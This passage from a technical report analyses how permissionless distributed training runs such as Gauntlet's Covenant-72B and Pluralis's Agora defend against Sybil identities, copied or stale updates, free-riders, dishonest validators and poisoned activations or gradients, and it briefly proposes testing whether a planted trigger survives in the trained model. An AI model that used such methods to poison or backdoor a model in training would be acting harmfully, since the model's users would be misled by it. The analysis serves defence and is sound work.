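Paying each worker only for what the group would lose without its update also makes copying unprofitable. But identical updates then all earn nothing, so a copier can reduce an honest worker's pay to zero.

### Looking for updates that move together

FoolsGold, a defence by Fung and colleagues, is designed to detect Sybil identities by their behaviour. It adds up each worker's updates over time, compares the directions of these totals for every pair of workers, and gives less weight to workers whose totals point the same way. It compares directions because an operator can freely change the length of an update but can't change its direction without weakening the attack. FoolsGold doesn't need evaluation data or an estimate of the number of attackers.

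FoolsGold needs honest workers to have different data, as when each worker holds a different digit. Lidin and colleagues assume the opposite about Gauntlet's workers, who all draw from the same corpus. Suppose honest workers send independent updates with the same noise as the single-GPU ones above. The cosine between two such updates is about 0.03, so they look unrelated. But if the true gradient keeps its direction, the noise gradually cancels as each worker's updates are added up. After $T$ rounds, the cosine between two workers' totals is about $T/(T+29)$, which is 0.5 after 29 rounds and 0.97 after 1,000. FoolsGold would then treat honest workers as one operator.

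Penalties for similarity can also reduce the reward for good work. Suppose 100 honest workers send updates like these, and the coordinator applies Agarwal and colleagues' penalty with the same setting as in their example. Each worker keeps 3.7% of its Shapley value. If one worker doubles its data, its update becomes less noisy and therefore more similar to all the others. It then keeps only 1.0%, so doubling its data would probably lower its pay.

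FoolsGold can also miss attackers. A lone attacker has no accomplice sending similar updates, and in the digit experiment a single malicious identity did considerable damage. An operator with several identities can make their updates differ, though this may weaken the attack. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) adds that comparing every pair of workers takes a lot of computation. A hundred workers form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 form 499,500. The paper proposes a successor, SybilWall, for networks without a central coordinator.

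### Fees, stakes and limited places

Another approach is to charge for each identity. But if duplicates go undetected, a flat fee affects honest workers almost as much as false ones. Suppose ten workers with equal scores share 100 tokens a week, so each earns 10. A second identity submitting the same update would bring its operator 8.2 more tokens. A weekly fee must exceed 8.2 tokens to deter this, which leaves each honest worker less than 1.8 to pay for hardware. With 100 workers, the second identity would add 98% of what the first earned alone, so a fee high enough to deter it would leave honest workers less than 2% of their earnings.

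A refundable stake is fairer, because the coordinator takes it only from workers it catches cheating, but its effect depends on how often it catches them. If the coordinator detects a duplicate in 1% of weeks, the stake must exceed 820 tokens, or 82 weeks of an honest worker's pay, to outweigh the extra 8.2 tokens per week. If the test mistakes similar honest workers for duplicates, such a stake would be risky for them. The network that Gauntlet runs on requires validators to stake tokens, but Lidin and colleagues mention no such requirement for workers.

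Limiting the number of places protects the coordinator's capacity to test updates. With 600 workers instead of 60, a coordinator that scores five per round would reach each worker only about once in 120 rounds. But one operator can still take most of the places. If newcomers replace the lowest earners, workers that submit copies of a strong update will keep their places while honest workers with weaker updates lose theirs.

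Hardware requirements can also raise the cost of entry. Workers in the Covenant run were each expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs, which are expensive data-centre processors. An operator with ten identities would need 80 of them if every identity had to do its own training, but only eight if copies passed as new work. Quinque and colleagues object that needing a multi-GPU server already shuts many people out of a permissionless run.

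## Copied, replayed and stale submissions, and how to check that work was done

Workers in Gauntlet can read one another's updates, so a worker can submit someone else's update as its own. It can also resend an old update or compute a new one from an outdated copy of the model. The loss score does little to prevent this and sometimes ranks recycled updates above honest ones.

### Why recycled updates score well

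A copy scores the same as the original, and an update from the previous round can score more than a fresh one. In the earlier one-parameter example, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ and $x = 1$, the correct update is 1. After the coordinator applies it with a step of 0.1, both $x$ and the correct update are 0.9. At a test step of 0.1, the fresh update scores 0.077 and the old one scores 0.085, because the old one is longer. If the coordinator scales both to the same length, their scores are equal.

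*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes free-riders that subtract one earlier version of the shared model from another. The difference is proportional to the average update of an earlier round, and averaging has removed most of the noise. Suppose again that the true gradient has length 1, the curvature is 1 and each update's noise has squared length 29. The coordinator averages 15 updates and applies a step of 0.1. In the next round, at a test step of 0.05, an honest worker's fresh update scores 0.004 on average, while the previous round's average scores 0.032. The free-rider therefore far outscores the honest workers while adding no new information.

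These examples overstate how useful old updates remain, because the curvature is the same in every direction and the gradient hardly changes direction between rounds. In a neural network, the steep parts of the gradient change quickly, so an old update becomes less useful sooner.

The loss score works better against free-riders that invent their updates. Fraboni and colleagues note that simple checks on the server can catch a worker that returns the model unchanged. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022) describes a bank that joins a shared loan-assessment project without contributing data and sends back the model it received plus random noise. The paper's defence tracks how often a worker's weights change, while *Free-riders in Federated Learning* proposes STD-DAGMM, which detects anomalous updates. A coordinator with evaluation data can test for free-riding more directly,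 because an unchanged model scores exactly zero and pure noise usually scores below zero. But if the test step is so long that honest updates also score below zero, a worker that does nothing will outrank them.

### The submission window

Gauntlet first checks that each submission was uploaded within a short window at the end of the round. Each worker uploads to its own cloud storage and posts the access key on the blockchain. The storage service records the upload time, and the blockchain provides a common clock.

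The window stops a worker from waiting until the round is over and then submitting the best update it has seen. Honest workers can also protect themselves by uploading near the end of the window, which leaves little time for copying. But an honest worker that waits too long may miss the deadline, and a copier needs only one worker to upload early. In the Covenant run, workers trained for 20 minutes per round and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so a successful copier avoids nearly all the work.

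### Training on assigned data

The second check is meant to catch copies that arrive on time. In each round, Lidin and colleagues assign every worker its own part of the training data. The worker must train on this part but may also use other text. When the coordinator tests an update, it measures the loss score on both the worker's assigned data and random data. Training on particular examples usually lowers the loss on them a little more than on other text, so an honest update should do better on the assigned data.

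The test uses this tendency to overfit as evidence of work. An update copied from another worker has no advantage on the copier's assigned data. An update replayed from an earlier round has none either, because the assignment changes every round. The coordinator already needs the score on random data to rank the workers, so the check adds only the score on assigned data, which roughly doubles the number of forward passes.

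A single comparison is unreliable, so the coordinator records only which score was higher and keeps a running average:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}(\text{score on assigned data} - \text{score on random data}).$$

The sign is +1 if the update did better on the assigned data and −1 if it did worse. The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight past results keep. Each worker starts with $\mu = 0$. The coordinator multiplies the worker's OpenSkill rating by this average, so a high rating counts for little if $\mu$ is close to zero.

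### How well the test separates copiers from honest workers

A copier does better on its assigned data about half the time, so its running average has a mean of zero. It still fluctuates, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}},$$

which is 0.23 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.07 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Suppose an honest worker does better on its assigned data 70% of the time. Its average is then $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a copier exceeds 0.4 about 4% of the time, and the honest worker falls below zero about 3% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, both are extremely rare.

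The more reliable setting reacts much more slowly. An honest worker that starts copying loses half its average after 7 tests with $\gamma = 0.9$, but only after 69 with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the coordinator tests 5 of 60 workers per round, it takes about 830 rounds to test one worker 69 times. New workers wait just as long to get half the credit they deserve.

A copier whose average is zero may still earn something, because Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score before it calculates payments. If three workers have equal ratings but averages of 0.4, 0 and −0.2, the copier, whose average is 0, gets a tenth of the money.

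The test also can't show how much work a worker did. It detects whether an update fits the assigned data slightly better than other data, so a worker who copies an update and adds a little training of their own may pass more often than chance.

### One update for several identities

An operator with several identities could train one update on the data assigned to all of them and submit it under each one. Lidin and colleagues don't discuss this case, so the following estimate is this report's own.

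If an update averages $k$ equal batches and only one was assigned to the identity under test, the features specific to that batch get a weight of $1/k$, and the update's advantage on the assigned data shrinks accordingly. But the update also contains less noise, so the difference between the two scores fluctuates less. The table assumes the same noise as before, spread evenly over all directions, and a 70% success rate for a worker that trains on its assigned batch alone.

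| Batches in the update | Better on assigned data | Average of $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 56% | 0.12 |

One update would therefore pass more often than not for every identity whose data it covers. Each identity's average falls as the operator adds more identities, but the operator still gets credit several times for the same update. Because of the check, the operator has to process all the assigned data, so the extra identities do take some work.

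The table also applies to an honest worker that trains on twice the data the coordinator assigned. Its average would fall from 0.40 to 0.28, and its rating would have to rise by 40% to compensate. The check for copying penalizes the extra effort that Gauntlet's designers want to reward. The worker could avoid part of the loss by training on its assigned data more than once, but this would be a poor use of computing time.

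In the Covenant run, Lidin and colleagues allowed workers' data assignments to overlap. If two workers have the same assigned data, one can submit a copy of the other's update and it will pass the check as often as the original does. If they share half their data, the copy would pass about 60% of the time under the same assumptions. Overlap within a round seems avoidable, since the main training text was enough for about 92,000 separate assignments and an average of only 24.4 workers were active per round.

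Of these 24.4 workers, an average of 16.9 contributed to the shared model. This gap doesn't show how common copying was. Lidin and colleagues mention suspected copying as one reason for leaving out a submission, but they also left out submissions for reasons such as low quality and failed checks, and never included more than 20 workers at a time.

### Workers with an outdated model

A worker that trains honestly on its assigned data can still send a poor update if its copy of the model is out of date. Gauntlet checks for this by asking each worker to report two values from every tensor, the blocks of numbers that make up the model. The coordinator compares these $N$ values with its own:

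$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{coordinator}} - \theta_i^{\text{worker}}\right|.$$

Parameters in the 1.2-billion-parameter run moved by $\alpha$ per round, so dividing the difference by $\alpha$ gives the approximate number of missed rounds. A worker fails if its score exceeds 3.

The score can greatly underestimate the delay, because a parameter that moves up in one round and down in the next ends where it began. If each move were equally likely to be up or down, a worker 3 rounds behind would score 1.5 on average, and a worker 14 rounds behind would score only 2.9. The score is more accurate when parameters keep moving in the same direction.

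The check also relies on values the workers report themselves. A worker with the current model can report the right values and then submit an old update, so the sync score is better at finding honest workers with faulty software than at finding cheats.

Gauntlet multiplies a worker's $\mu$ by 0.75 each time the worker fails this check, misses the submission window, sends nothing or sends a file in the wrong format. Several failures in the same round count as one. If no new loss test changes $\mu$ in between, it falls to 32% of its original value after four failed rounds in a row and to about 10% after eight. When $\mu$ is negative, the penalty helps the worker, because multiplying by 0.75 raises $\mu$ towards zero.

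### The Gauntlet simulation

In the simulation described earlier, where the worker with twice as much data came first, Lidin and colleagues had the delayed worker pause for three rounds early in the run and then continue from its outdated model. It soon fell behind, so the loss score can reveal a stale model without other checks if the worker stays out of date for long enough. This is consistent with the replay examples, because there the update is one round old and the gradient keeps its direction.

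The simulation didn't include a copier or a replayed update. Its published results concern the loss score and the rating built on it, so they don't show how often the assigned-data test penalises honest workers by mistake. That error rate probably depends on the model's size and the amount of data in each update.

An earlier version of Gauntlet let the workers' models drift from the coordinator's. Lidin and colleagues found that they often couldn't tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from the difference between the models. They concluded that a shared starting point is critical for comparing workers fairly.

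### Committing to an update before revealing it

A coordinator can prevent copying within a round by splitting submission into two steps. Each worker first publishes a hash of its update, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the update but changes if the update does. After the deadline for hashes, the workers publish their updates, and the coordinator rejects any that don't match their hashes. Copiers can't see another worker's update until it is too late to submit a hash of it.

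The hash has to cover the worker's identity as well as the update. Otherwise, a copier could publish another worker's hash, wait for that worker to reveal its update, and then reveal the same update. Gauntlet's published design has no commitment step.

Commitments don't stop an operator from sharing an update among its own identities before the deadline, and they don't stop replays, since updates from earlier rounds are already public. The coordinator can look for both by comparing updates directly. In the running example, two honest updates from the same round have a cosine of about 0.03, whereas an exact copy has a cosine of 1 with the original. If a copier adds noise with the same norm as the update, the cosine is still about 0.7, and the loss score falls from 0.0125 to −0.025. A copier that adds enough noise to hide the copy therefore loses much of the score it hoped to gain. If an operator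 trained one update on several identities' data and submitted it unchanged under each name, the coordinator could spot it just as easily.

### Proof-of-learning

The checks so far look for signs of work in the finished update. A coordinator could instead repeat part of the computation. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that whoever trains a model should keep a log with

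- copies of the model's weights, saved at regular intervals;
- the examples used at each step and a signature of that data;
- the learning rate and other settings.

A verifier picks two consecutive saved copies of the model, repeats the training steps between them and compares its result with the second copy. To save time, it checks only the stretches in which the weights moved furthest. A verifier that repeats five stretches of 12 steps from a 390-step pass through the data does about 15% of the original work.

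To stop others from stealing the log and claiming it as their own, the trainer encrypts it so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

Repeating a computation never gives exactly the same result, because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run. Jia and colleagues measured the error on a small network trained on CIFAR-10 images. When they repeated a single step, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two separately trained models. When they repeated the whole training from the same starting weights, with the same examples in the same order, it grew to 96% of that distance. The verifier therefore has to repeat training in short stretches and accept small differences.

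Saving frequent copies of the weights takes a lot of space. For a 72-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, each copy is 144 gigabytes, not counting the optimiser's data. A compressed update in the Covenant run was only about 2 gigabytes.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that someone who already has a trained model can fabricate a log that passes these checks, using a fraction of the computation that training takes. A fixed tolerance for rounding errors also lets through small enough false steps. If the verifier always checks the largest changes, a cheat knows in advance which parts of the log have to be genuine. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks train, though they consider commitments promising.

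In shared training, a participant who copies an update would need a similar attack to invent a false training history for it. This is harder if the coordinator fixes the starting model and the data for each round, because the copier would have to explain how training on its own assigned data produced an update that someone else computed from different data.

A verifier can check a random sample of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), checking 50 of 1,000 epochs took each verifier 6.1% of the training time. The only attack that succeeded in its experiments was to do some of the training honestly and fake the rest. Random checks catch large frauds much more reliably than small ones. Someone who fakes 100 of the 1,000 epochs has about a 0.5% chance of avoiding all 50 checks, while someone who fakes only 10 has a 60% chance. The remaining defence against small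 frauds is a penalty much larger than the amount saved.

### Random rechecks during training

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, built random checks into the training itself. Their system has no trusted coordinator, so the workers check one another:

1. A public random number determines the examples that each worker must use.
2. Each worker computes its gradient and publishes a hash of it.
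3. The workers exchange and combine their gradients.
4. They jointly generate a new random number, which selects some workers as checkers and assigns each one a target.
5. Each checker recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing a new one of its own.

If the checker reports a mismatch, all the other workers repeat the calculation. They ban the target if it cheated and the checker if the accusation was false. Every worker commits to its gradient before the draw, so it can't choose to be honest only when it will be checked.

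In tests on CIFAR-10, 7 of 16 workers attacked together from step 1,000. With two checkers per step, which used an eighth of all the computing power, the model quickly recovered from every attack tested. With one checker, it quickly recovered from all but one. The system usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps. This is consistent with the average of about 37 steps that honest checkers should need to find all seven attackers, if each step draws one checker and one target uniformly at random and dishonest checkers never accuse anyone.

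Gorbunov and colleagues tried an attack that used real gradients that were 1,000 steps old, but left it out of the results for their larger language-model experiment because it was ineffective. Stale updates are therefore weak sabotage, at least against a system that also limits outliers, and the main damage is that someone gets paid for them.

The method requires public data and an honest majority of workers. To stop one operator from registering a majority, Gorbunov and colleagues suggest that newcomers compute honest gradients for many steps before their work counts. An operator's influence would then depend on its computing power and not on how many identities it registers.

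A trusted coordinator could use a simpler version and repeat one randomly chosen update per round. In the Covenant run, this would have taken as much hardware as one additional worker. Each round averaged 17 updates, so a worker that copied every round would have gone undetected for about 17 rounds, or six hours. Rounding errors over 30 training steps might prevent an exact match, but the check wouldn't need one, because a copied update would probably look almost unrelated to the one the coordinator computed from the assigned data.

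### Settling disputes with one small calculation

The coordinator may not have enough hardware to repeat even one update. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) has two or more providers do the same job and compares their results. If the results differ, the providers send a referee hashes of their saved models, which the referee uses to find the first training step where they disagree. They then send hashes for each operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only the first disputed operation to find out who is wrong, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

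The correct result wins if at least one provider is honest. If all the providers submit the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to check. An operator with two identities could therefore defeat the method if both got the same job.

This works only if honest providers get exactly the same numbers on different hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order of operations, which prevents graphics processors from using some of their usual shortcuts. Training a 1-billion-parameter model with RepOps took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre processor, and 374% longer on the older T4. Two providers doing the same job would therefore use between 3.3 and 9.5 times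 the normal processor time in total.

A cryptographic proof would let anyone verify the result without repeating the work, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself. Arun and colleagues cite an example in which proving one training step of a 125-million-parameter network took about 15 minutes.

This version of RepOps supports only one processor per provider and only 32-bit numbers, which take more memory than the formats large runs normally use. Each worker in the Covenant run used at least eight processors, so they couldn't have used it.

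### What recomputation forbids

| Check | Additional computation | What the worker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet's assigned-data test | About as many forward passes as the loss score itself | Include its assigned data |
| Proof-of-learning | 6% to 15% of training in the examples above, plus storage | Record its data and settings |
| Random rechecks | An eighth of all computing power with 2 checkers among 16 workers | Use exactly the prescribed examples |
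| Verde | 2.3 to 8.5 times the original work with two providers and RepOps | Run exactly the prescribed program |
| Cryptographic proof | At least 10,000 times the original work | Run exactly the program that the proof covers |

Lidin and colleagues object that such checks leave no room for improvement, and this objection applies fully to Verde. A worker that processed twice as much data would get a different result and lose the dispute, even if its update was better. Gauntlet would give the better update a higher loss score, although the worker might do worse on the assigned-data test.

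The objection is weaker for proof-of-learning. A worker can choose its own data and learning rate as long as it records them and uses an accepted training algorithm. A coordinator could therefore pay according to the loss score and use random rechecks only to confirm that workers produced their updates as claimed. Workers would have to disclose their methods, which they may want to keep secret from competitors. They could encrypt the records so that only the coordinator can read them, but they would still have to trust the coordinator not to share what it learns. A worker with a new algorithm would still need approval before using it.

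## What public training runs show, and who scores the scorer

Gauntlet has scored updates from strangers in two long training runs, and both produced working language models. This is good evidence that permissionless training is possible, but weaker evidence that the loss score works, because the organisers didn't design either run to test it.

### Templar-1B

The first run lasted 20,000 rounds and produced Templar-1B. Lidin and colleagues compared it with two other models trained for the same number of rounds. They trained one centrally with AdamW and took the other's results from the paper that introduced DeMo, the compression method Templar-1B's workers used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on tests of sentence completion (HellaSwag), physical common sense (PIQA) and school science (ARC-Easy).

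| Model | Training text | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | FineWebEdu | 100–200 billion | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW | FineWebEdu | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo | Dolma | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

PIQA has about 1,800 questions and ARC-Easy about 2,400, so a score on either has a standard error of roughly one percentage point. Templar-1B and the AdamW model differ by half a point at most, which is too little to show which is better. Templar-1B has a larger lead over the DeMo model, but the DeMo model was trained on different text. Templar-1B's training data, FineWebEdu, favours educational pages, which may well help with the school science questions in ARC-Easy.

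The open network therefore matched central training round for round, though possibly with more data.

### Covenant-72B

The larger run, published in March 2026, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues compared it with K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, both trained in conventional data centres. They also compared it with INTELLECT-1, which approved participants trained over the internet.

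| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
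| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |

Averaged over the seven tests, Covenant-72B scores 69.6, K2 69.3 and LLaMA-2-70B 71.3. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and by that measure Covenant-72B used 12% less than K2 and 43% less than LLaMA-2-70B. This is a respectable result for a model trained over ordinary internet connections. But K2 and LLaMA-2-70B were old by 2026, so similar scores don't show that the method can match the best models of that year.

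Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, came from the short final phase of training on higher-quality data. Before that phase, it scored 62.5 and trailed both larger comparison models. About 14 billion tokens later, it scored 67.1, while four of its other six scores had fallen slightly. The organisers chose the data for this phase, so the improvement is only weak evidence of how well Gauntlet selected workers.

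The same applies to the chat version, which the organisers fine-tuned outside the network on another 14.8 billion tokens. It beat K2's chat version on following instructions, 64.7 to 45.5, but lost on school mathematics problems, 63.9 to 79.0.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons aren't fully controlled, because the models differ in data, tokeniser and training recipe. INTELLECT-1 is seven times smaller, which limits its use for comparing open participation with approved participation.

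### Who took part

At least 70 registered identities contributed to Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, since an identity on the blockchain can change owners. But one operator can hold several identities, so the number of operators could be lower than 70.

On average, 24.4 workers were active per round and 16.9 contributed, so the coordinator left out 31% of submissions. That isn't an estimate of how many workers were dishonest, because the organisers kept spare workers active to quickly replace any that dropped out, and the 16.9 include any cheats the coordinator failed to detect.

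The papers are also vague about attacks. Lidin and colleagues report that scaling updates to a common length "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers" in practice, but they describe no particular incident. This implies that the first run had some Byzantine workers, but they don't say how many there were, what they sent or whether they meant harm.

### What a fair test would need

A run can succeed because its defences worked or because nobody attacked it seriously. Even under attack, defences other than the scoring might have been enough. Suppose a coordinator scales 17 updates to equal length and averages them, and three point exactly backwards. Ignoring noise, the average is 11/17, or about 65%, as long as it would be if all were honest, so training slows but continues. Scaling alone could therefore have kept either run going despite a small amount of sabotage.

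The organisers have published no comparison run without the loss score. Repeating a 72-billion-parameter run would be very expensive, but they could do a smaller test using only the submitted updates. All the workers start a round from the same model and upload their updates to storage. If the organisers kept those files, they could take a few hundred rounds and compare three averages on held-out text: all the updates, the ones Gauntlet chose, and an equal number picked at random. This would show how much the selection helped in a single round.

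It wouldn't measure how the score changed people's behaviour. Some cheats may have stayed away because of it, and some honest workers may have processed more data to improve their scores. To measure those effects, the organisers would need separate runs with different payment rules, though these could use much smaller models.

Neither paper reports a test for planted behaviour, which may not show up in benchmark scores. The organisers could ask a trusted participant to plant a harmless trigger and check whether it survives in the finished model. If it did, that would show that the defences can fail, but if it disappeared, that would show only that this attempt had failed.

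### Trusting the validator

This report has so far assumed that the coordinator is honest. On Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted both runs, several validators share the scoring. Each must stake tokens, which it can lose for dishonest or faulty work, and a procedure called Yuma consensus combines their scores to set workers' pay.

In Gauntlet's first version, the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of top workers whose updates everyone averaged. If that validator was mistaken or dishonest, it could fill the average with bad updates, however carefully the other validators scored them. It also told new workers where to find a saved copy of the model. Lidin and colleagues gave one validator both tasks for simplicity and say that later versions could decentralise them.

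The synchronisation check also makes it hard for workers to reject the validator's list of updates. If a worker thinks the list is wrong and averages different updates, its model drifts away from the validator's, so it fails the check and loses pay.

Because the updates are public, anyone with enough hardware and storage can apply the listed updates to an old copy of the model and check whether the result matches the new copy. Verifying the scores is harder, because the validator would have to reveal its evaluation examples after each round and prove that it hadn't picked them to favour someone. Botcoin's method of tying the draw of examples to a later blockchain block would provide such a proof.

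### Validators that copy

Extra validators help only if they do their own scoring. A validator that copies another's published scores avoids running a 72-billion-parameter model. If the network rates validators by how closely their scores agree, copying is also safer than honest scoring, because an honest validator with a small sample will sometimes disagree by chance.

Five validators that use independent samples reduce the noise in their average score by a factor of about 2.2. If four of them copy the fifth, the average is as noisy as a single validator's score, and any mistake the fifth makes appears to have the support of all five. Staking makes false identities expensive for validators, but it doesn't prevent copying, and it gives the most influence to whoever holds the most tokens, who may not be the most accurate.

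Validators could commit to their scores before revealing them, just as workers can commit to updates. This would prevent copying within a round, but a validator could still copy scores from the previous round. In Gauntlet, most workers go untested in any one round and keep the same loss rating, so last round's scores are still nearly right. Scores would have to stay secret for many rounds to make copying useless, and honest workers would then wait longer to learn that something was wrong with their updates.

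A permissionless run also depends on parties that don't score anything. Both runs sent all updates through commercial cloud storage, so an outage there could have halted training. A run also depends on who controls the underlying network. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 in a dispute over control.

### When the layers are on different machines

Every worker in the Gauntlet runs trained the whole model, which takes expensive hardware when the model is large. Pipeline parallelism lowers that requirement by splitting the model into stages of consecutive layers and giving each worker only one stage. The first stage processes the text, and each stage sends its output, called activations, to the next until the last stage, which computes the loss. Gradients then travel back through the stages, and each worker uses them to adjust its own layers.

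Splitting a model into stages run by different workers makes the loss score much harder to use. A coordinator can test a complete update before applying it, but false activations enter other workers' calculations immediately. If the loss then rises, any worker along the route could be responsible. There are also far more messages to check. With 2,048 texts per training step and seven stages, about 24,600 sets of activations and gradients pass between stages in each step, compared with 15 or 20 updates per round in the Gauntlet runs.

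Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report a seven-stage run of this kind in *Agora*. It trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, using 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards. At most about 60 took part at once. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

Agora relies mainly on checks made before a machine joins. A central service tests the machine's memory, connection and network location, and verifies that it runs an unmodified copy of the official software. It then issues a signed credential that expires unless the service renews it, so the organisers can exclude a worker that misbehaves. These rules leave less room for experiment than Gauntlet does. The software check is also hard to enforce on a machine that someone else controls, because that person can try to disguise a modified program as the original.

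Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, kept the most sensitive jobs for itself. Only its own machines ran the first and last stages, which left contributors with 20 of the model's 32 layers. It also ran four workers of its own in each middle stage. Workers in the same stage averaged a twentieth of their weights every 20 steps, and only Pluralis machines calculated those averages. Workers that have processed more texts count for more in the average, but in the published algorithm each worker reports its own total. Unless something else verifies that total, a worker could gain influence by exaggerating it.

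Agora's final training loss was 2.41. Avraham and colleagues compared Agora with a centralised run that used the same compression methods, and Agora's loss was only slightly higher. The centralised run covered 27,000 steps, so the comparison leaves out the rest of Agora's 60,000. Agora's loss rose when many contributors left at once around step 40,000, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

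This run is strong evidence that training can survive unreliable machines, but much weaker evidence that it can survive hostile ones, because Avraham and colleagues didn't test the run with deliberate attackers.

### Scoring a worker by its routes

A coordinator can still get some information from the loss. Agora sends each text through one worker per stage. Pluralis runs the last stage, so it could record the loss for every route. A worker that sends bad activations should then have a higher average loss than others in the same stage. Quinque and colleagues proposed a similar idea for their own system.

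Suppose the loss varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a bad worker raises it by 0.01. The effect reaches two standard errors after about 3,600 texts. If 15 workers share a stage equally, each processes about 137 texts per step, so the coordinator would need roughly 26 steps. This method takes no extra forward passes, but it needs many more texts than the loss score because the difficulty of each text no longer cancels out.

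The method also misses a worker that sends correct activations forward and false gradients back. The last stage has already computed the loss by the time those gradients arrive, so the damage appears only later, in other workers' layers.

### SENTINEL

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), also from Pluralis, places trusted verifiers between the stages. All activations and gradients pass through a verifier, which keeps a running average of what the workers in each stage send. It measures how far each new message is from that average in four ways, including the mean absolute difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign.

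To decide what counts as unusual, the verifier uses the quartiles $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ of recent distances from workers that passed. It flags a message with distance $\Gamma$ if

$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1).$$

If the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and $k$ is 1.5, SENTINEL flags any distance of at least 1.3 or at most 0.7. For normally distributed distances, that would flag about 4% of honest messages, so SENTINEL adjusts $k$ to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%. It removes a worker after five violations or one extreme violation, and 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation.

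Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be too high for a long run. An honest worker wrongly flagged at that rate would collect violations faster than it lost them, and SENTINEL would ban it after about 900 steps on average. The test without attackers reported no false bans in 5,000 steps, so the actual rate was presumably lower.

The main experiments trained a model with 600 million parameters on 128 workers, eight in each of 16 stages. Two workers in each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at the same time. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

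| What malicious workers sent | Caught | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros as activations | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Reversed gradients | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Gradients with 10% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

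The first two rows are encouraging for networks that pay their workers, because a worker might send messages like these to avoid doing its job. After six or seven steps, SENTINEL banned the workers that sent zeros.

It caught none of the workers that reversed gradients or flipped their signs. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too weak to detect do little harm, and they prove that under simplified conditions the remaining error is proportional to the alarm threshold. But these attacks raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.17, which isn't negligible, since doubling the model's size in another of the paper's experiments lowered the loss by only about 0.1. Oddly, flipping 1% of the signs did more damage than flipping all of them.

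The results were also less reliable for larger models. Dolatabadi and colleagues claim F1 scores consistently above 90%, but SENTINEL scored 79.6% on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 176 workers because it missed almost a third of the attackers. When attackers replayed old activations in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught them all, but more than 60% of the workers it flagged were honest.

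### The honest majority returns

SENTINEL assumes that fewer than half the workers in every stage are malicious, and that all of them are honest during an initial warm-up, which took 1,000 steps in the experiments. It needs an honest majority because it compares workers with what is normal for their stage. The loss score does not need one because it measures whether each worker helps.

This assumption can easily fail when stages are small. In the main experiments, every stage had exactly two malicious workers out of eight. If the 32 malicious workers had been assigned at random to the 128 places, there would have been a more than 80% chance that at least one stage lacked an honest majority. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment protects every stage if the total number of malicious workers is low enough, but with eight workers per stage their formula gives no guarantee at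 95% confidence. With 100 per stage, it allows about a third of all workers to be malicious.

SENTINEL was also tested against attackers who knew how it works and tried to imitate its running average while drifting slowly towards a chosen target. It caught all of them. But this attack doubled the loss when nothing stopped it, so the result doesn't show how well SENTINEL would detect a gentler drift.

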